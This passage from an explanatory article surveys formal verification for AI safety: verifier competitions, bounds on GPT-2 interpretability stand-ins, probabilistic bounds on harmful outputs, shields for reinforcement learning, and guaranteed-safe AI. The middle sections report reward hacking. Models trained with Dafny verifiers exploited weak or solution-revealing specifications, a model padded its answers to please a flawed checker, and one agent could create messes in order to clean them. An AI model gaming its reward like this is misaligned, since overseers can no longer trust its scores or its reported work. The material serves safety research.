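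Rounding is a subtler problem. Most verification algorithms treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of additions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for claiming a proof. They run every counterexample on fixed software versions and acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold when the network runs on a particular chip. Some tools account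 for rounding, but PyRAT's developers, for example, promise this only for CPUs, not for the GPUs that make large problems manageable.

One remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a much simpler program can check, so that users have to trust only the checker. Several groups have built verifiers that do this, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. A proof for a hard query can become very long because it has to justify every case in the search. Such proofs also do not fix the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic unless the checker models the rounding.

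### Language models

The competition's two sentence classifiers show how researchers can verify a system that processes language without verifying the language model inside it. One classifier detects users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other works on medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model, so the numbers for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

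Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verifiers to parts of the language model itself, mainly GPT-2, from 2019. They study the small stand-in networks that interpretability researchers fit to a model's layers. A stand-in imitates a layer using only a few active units at a time, and each unit has a readable label. An auditor could use the labels to notice, for instance, that a request concerns growing a pathogen. In one example, a light paraphrase of such a request changes the dominant labels to ones about workplace culture.

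The verifier computes the smallest limit δ it can prove on the difference between a layer's values and the stand-in's across a set of inputs, such as a sentence and all its variants with synonyms. An attack instead looks for inputs where the difference is large. For the first layer of GPT-2, δ was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own internal values moved under such rewording. δ was larger in later layers, and the attacks confirmed that the mismatch was real and not just due to loose bounds. Retraining the stand-in at layer 6 cut the provable limit by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active labels provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed.

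A small δ shows that the labels track the layer closely, but not that the model is safe, and the certificates for separate layers cannot yet be combined into one for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they estimate each layer's input set from sample sentences instead of computing it from the layers before. Joining the certificates would require every possible output of one block of layers to fit inside the input set assumed for the next. At layer 6, that set was still about five times too small. Other groups, including Duong, Le and Nguyen with *ZonoGPT* (2026), are working on bounds for whole models.

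A stronger verifier would not be enough either, because the property to be proved is often false. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next word in 21 percent of Ladner and Althoff's tests. A verifier asked to prove that the prediction never changes would often find a counterexample.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

For large models, researchers can bound a probability instead of covering every case. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt is harmful, as judged by a word list, a classifier or a person. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to computed probabilities, so the possible answers form a tree. With 100,000 possible tokens and answers of 128 tokens, the tree has about 10^640 branches.

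Nazeri and colleagues search a small part of this tree, guided by patterns in the model's internal values that tend to precede harmful text. Once a partial answer is harmful, they count all its continuations as harmful. They multiply the token probabilities along each harmful branch and add the results. Since the unexplored branches can only add to the total, the sum is a sound lower bound on p, even if the search was poor.

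A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer can prove that a model poses a risk but not that it is safe. In one experiment, the prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive, and the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million. That bound would still hold if half of all answers were harmful. When the search finds no harmful answer, the bound is zero, which is no evidence of safety.

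Safety requires an upper bound, and the only one available here comes from sampling. If n independent answers include no harmful one, the standard formula gives

p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 1,000 harmless answers and 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 0.53 percent. If p were higher than that, a run of 1,000 harmless answers would occur less than once in 200 attempts. Such a run can still happen by luck, so the bound is statistical and not a proof about the model.

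A limit of 0.53 percent allows up to 5,300 harmful answers per million. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers would need about 5.3 million harmless answers in a row. Nazeri and colleagues generated only 1,000 tokens per experiment, enough for a dozen to a hundred answers. Their upper bounds ranged from about 4 to 28 percent. In the explosives experiment, the true probability could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 5 percent.

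Both bounds apply to one prompt and one setting of the model's randomness. Nazeri and colleagues hope to extend the method to distributions of prompts. That would bound the average risk for typical users, but an attacker does not choose prompts at random and can keep rewording a request until one version works.

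## Can a proof stop unsafe actions and reward hacking?

Today's verifiers cannot handle large learned models, but the rules for acting safely can be much simpler than the network that picks the actions. A shield is a verified monitor that restricts a learning agent to actions proved safe under a model of its environment. Engineers complete the proofs in advance for each state, and the agent chooses freely among the safe actions. The agent itself does not have to be verified, so it can be any size and keep changing as it learns. Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward, because trying an unsafe action can do damage.

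### The braking example

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the idea with a car approaching a stop sign. At each decision the car either accelerates at a rate A or brakes at a rate b, and at most ε seconds pass before the next decision. Its speed is v and the distance to the sign is d. The shield always permits braking, but it permits acceleration only if

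2b·d ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s², and decides every half second which to do. If it accelerates for half a second, it covers 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 m. The total is 17.35 m, which matches the formula. The car may therefore accelerate if it has 20 m free, but must brake if it has only 15 m. It will still stop in time, because braking from 10 m/s takes 10 m.

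The proof rests on the invariant v² ≤ 2b·d, which means that the car can still stop before the sign if it brakes now. Braking preserves this condition, and the shield permits acceleration only if the condition will still hold at the next decision. The car therefore never passes the sign, however many decisions the agent makes. The proof does not depend on the reward, so this holds even for an agent that is rewarded only for speed and tries to accelerate at every decision.

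The model of the car does appear in the proof. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 20.4 m to stop. The shield would still let it accelerate with 20 m free, and the car would overshoot the sign by almost 40 cm. A sensor that overstates the free distance has the same effect. If engineers know that the reading can be up to 3 m too high, they can raise the required distance to 20.35 m, but they can't allow for an error they don't know about.

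### Learning behind a shield

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined a shield with a second monitor that checks whether the world is behaving as the model predicts. The safety proof applies as long as the model's predictions hold. If they fail, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to conditions that the model covers. They tested this in a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control.

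A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidates. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every candidate, and it discards candidates that contradict what it observes. A car whose brakes might deliver either 4 or 5 m/s² would at first need 20.4 m of clear road ahead before it could accelerate, but only 17.35 m once a braking test had ruled out the lower value. In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration, the new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204.

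The theorem behind this result requires one of the candidates to be accurate. If none is, observations may eventually rule them all out. The basic algorithm as published then has no conditions left to check actions against, so it allows the agent to do anything.

Earlier shields also relied on exact positions, usually taken from a simulator. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) used images instead. They trained an object detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting an image of each safety-relevant object onto a background. The detector passes these objects' positions to the shield, while the agent learns from the whole image. If the agent picks an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a random safe one. The table compares a standard learning algorithm with and without the shield, using the median of at least four runs.

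| Task | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield | Final reward without shield | Final reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The cleaning task deliberately includes an opportunity for reward hacking. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes take its place, so the agent can earn more by causing messes and then cleaning them up. Russell and colleagues describe a vacuum cleaner with the same flaw. The shield prevented this hack, but only because the designers had separately specified that collisions are unsafe. If the agent could have made messes without hitting anything, the shield would have allowed the hack.

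The safety theorem also assumes that the detector never misplaces an object by more than a fixed distance. Hunt and colleagues did not prove this for their detector, which only had to handle visually simple simulations. They call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. However, Fulton and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the image study, write that three common assumptions break down in real autonomous systems: that the positions of relevant objects are known, that designers know what every other agent might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate. They also tried penalising the agent whenever the shield rejected an action. The agent performed worse and did not learn to avoid unsafe states, which suggests that the shield has to stay in place after training.

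A shield fixed in advance can be needlessly strict, so Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) update it during training in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. Their system uses the neural network's action if even the worst possible outcome stays within a set of states proved safe, and otherwise uses a simple backup controller. After each round of learning, it fits a new backup controller to the improved behaviour and proves that controller safe, without ever having to verify the network. The resulting agents outperformed agents with fixed shields on control problems.

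Several papers try to do without an exact model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses samples to estimate a range for each probability in the model and builds a shield that is safe under the worst values in those ranges. The shield permits every policy that is safe under those values. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to enlarge the set of safe states and another to check the enlargement before the shield adopts it. *RECREG* (2026) has a mode that relies on a learned estimate of safety instead of an explicit model.

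These methods allow shields to be used more widely, but their guarantees are weaker than the one for the stop sign. Ranges estimated from samples contain the true probabilities with high confidence, but not certainty. *RECREG*'s model-free mode has a proof that learning converges in the long run, but the proof doesn't guarantee that each action along the way is safe.

Shields have also been hard to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that they are not used in ordinary practice because of a lack of software, without which users needed expertise in formal methods and had to build the models themselves. The paper presents a Python library that connects a shield generator to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training agents.

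### Six causes of reward hacking

A shield limits what an agent can do, whereas reward hacking starts with what the agent gets paid for. Amodei and colleagues, who suggested verification as one defence among ten, list six causes of reward hacking. A proof can help with each of them to a different extent:

| Cause | Example | What a proof can do |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated systems | Bugs in Super Mario let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game | Rule out specified kinds of bugs in the reward code |
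| Environmental embedding | An agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score | Show that the agent's software cannot alter the reward code, but not that it cannot damage the sensor or coerce the people who give the reward |
| Abstract rewards | A learned reward function gives absurdly high scores to some inputs | Limit the scores of a small network, but not show that a high score is deserved |
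| Partially observed goals | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes | Enforce particular rules, such as keeping the camera on |
| Goodhart's law (a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target) | A robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain | Cap the use of bleach, but not turn it into a measure of cleanliness |
| Feedback loops | Popular advertisements appear in larger type, which makes them more popular | Limit the growth, provided the model of how people respond is right |

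Verification works best against bugs and software tampering because the properties that rule them out can be specified clearly. For example, "this program never writes outside its memory" means the same thing to the designer and the verifier. A verified kernel such as seL4 can also keep the agent's program separate from the program that computes its reward.

The other causes of reward hacking remain even if the reward code has no bugs and the agent cannot tamper with it. Designers can ban each trick they think of, but a ban on pouring bleach down the drain doesn't stop the robot from spraying it on a clean floor. To rule out every such trick, they would need a formula that defines a clean office. If they had that formula and a way to measure what it refers to, they could have rewarded cleanliness directly.

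Some dangers, such as collisions, are easier to specify than goals. In those cases a shield can prevent the worst effects of a bad reward, although the agent may still do the wrong thing within the shield's limits.

### Formal checkers as the reward

Recent experiments with language models test this reasoning by using a formal verifier to compute the reward. Several use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its written specification.

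In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications, using 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or switched off the verifier also received 0.

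The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had risen from 0.595 to 0.752. Tan attributes this gap to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to the training tasks. The gap alone does not show reward hacking, which could raise both scores.

Tan examined the model's answers to five validation tasks over the course of training and found evidence of reward hacking in the programs. In the two main patterns, the specification was either so weak that a trivial program satisfied it or already contained the solution. The verifier made no mistake in these cases, since the programs did meet the specifications. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the reward came from such answers.

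Tan then asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate tasks from a larger collection, and kept the 1,149 tasks out of 2,334 whose specifications seemed reasonably faithful and not too easy. With the same kind of training on these tasks, the validation reward peaked at only 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A larger model that received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts did better, solving 31.1 percent of the validation tasks after training, up from 5.4 percent before. Tan had to rely on a language model's judgement to filter the tasks because no verifier can check whether a specification is the right one.

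*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed the task and trained models to write specifications for existing programs. Verification is a poor reward here because every program satisfies a vacuous specification, one that demands nothing. Even a meaningful specification can be too weak. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it would accept 100 as well as 5.

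The team therefore ran each program, altered its outputs to create wrong answers, and tested whether the model's specification rejected them. A specification could earn 0.05 for being readable, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for passing verification and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong answers. A vacuous specification would have earned 0.50 from the first three parts, while a serious attempt that failed verification earned 0.20, so the team gave vacuous specifications zero to keep the model from settling on them.

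Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model produced a verified specification within eight attempts for 11.2 percent of 232 programs from a separate benchmark. After training, it did so for 16.8 percent. The average share of wrong answers rejected, also with eight attempts, rose from 21.4 to 27.0 percent. When the team trained a smaller model without the reward for verification, the model rejected more wrong answers, but fewer of its specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues point out that their tests compare a specification with the program, not with what the programmer wanted, so if the program has a bug, a specification with a perfect score describes the bug.

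In most such experiments, nobody can compute the reward that the designers intended. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the team could compute it. A model has to name the features of a request that determined whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. Each request has ten features, with 124,416 possible combinations, so the team could work out the correct reasons for every decision.

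In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on several flawed checkers and also scored its answers with the exact checker. One flawed checker rewarded any list of features sufficient to determine the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones, and the model learned to pad its lists. After 150 training steps, the flawed checker gave it an average score of 0.940 on 96 new cases, while its score from the exact checker had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with the exact checker reached 0.871 on average. A proof that the flawed checker computed sufficiency correctly would not have helped, because sufficiency was the wrong thing to reward.

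Some flaws were harmless. A checker based on an outdated set of rules often gave the wrong score but still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and models trained with it reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. By contrast, the sufficiency checker preferred the worse explanation in about 21 percent of test comparisons, and the team could measure this error rate before training began.

The sufficiency checker also caused damage in all ten follow-up runs, which used different software and, in some cases, a different model, but in three of them the damage was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The loss relative to exact training ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

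Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger may cause its true performance to stall or collapse. Formal proof checking can also produce such approvals if the statement proved does not capture the intended problem. One audit they cite reported 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove, though only 398 of the findings had mechanical proofs.

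### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from cars and short programs to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Together these must produce a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification in the modelled world. The guarantee need not be an absolute proof, and there may be several world models or a probability distribution over them. The braking shield is a small example of this structure.

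Sceptics object that nobody can model or specify the relevant parts of the world well enough. The stop sign example needs only a few equations, but proving that a molecule designed by an AI will not harm patients would require an accurate model of the human body. A proof about an AI that advises a government would require a model of how millions of people respond. The Dafny experiments support the objection about specification, because even specifications for short programs often failed to capture what the programs were for.

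Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Where knowledge is lacking, the model can conservatively allow for more outcomes than can really happen. Fulton and Platzer's sets of candidate models show how this can work on a small scale.

However, a cautious model can also block useful actions. If engineers know only that the car's brakes deliver between 2 and 5 m/s², the shield must require a distance of 35.5 m instead of 17.35 m before it permits acceleration. If a model covered everything that might happen in a human body, it might be impossible to prove any useful drug safe. The proposal also requires the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. That is manageable for "the car stops before the sign" but not, with present knowledge, for "the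 system causes no serious harm".

The reply is therefore convincing for narrow tasks with clear specifications, such as controlling a machine or writing well-specified software, but the objection still holds for a general assistant that talks to people and acts on the open internet. Better automated provers would make guarantees easier to check, but someone would still have to supply a suitable world model and a specification of what people want.
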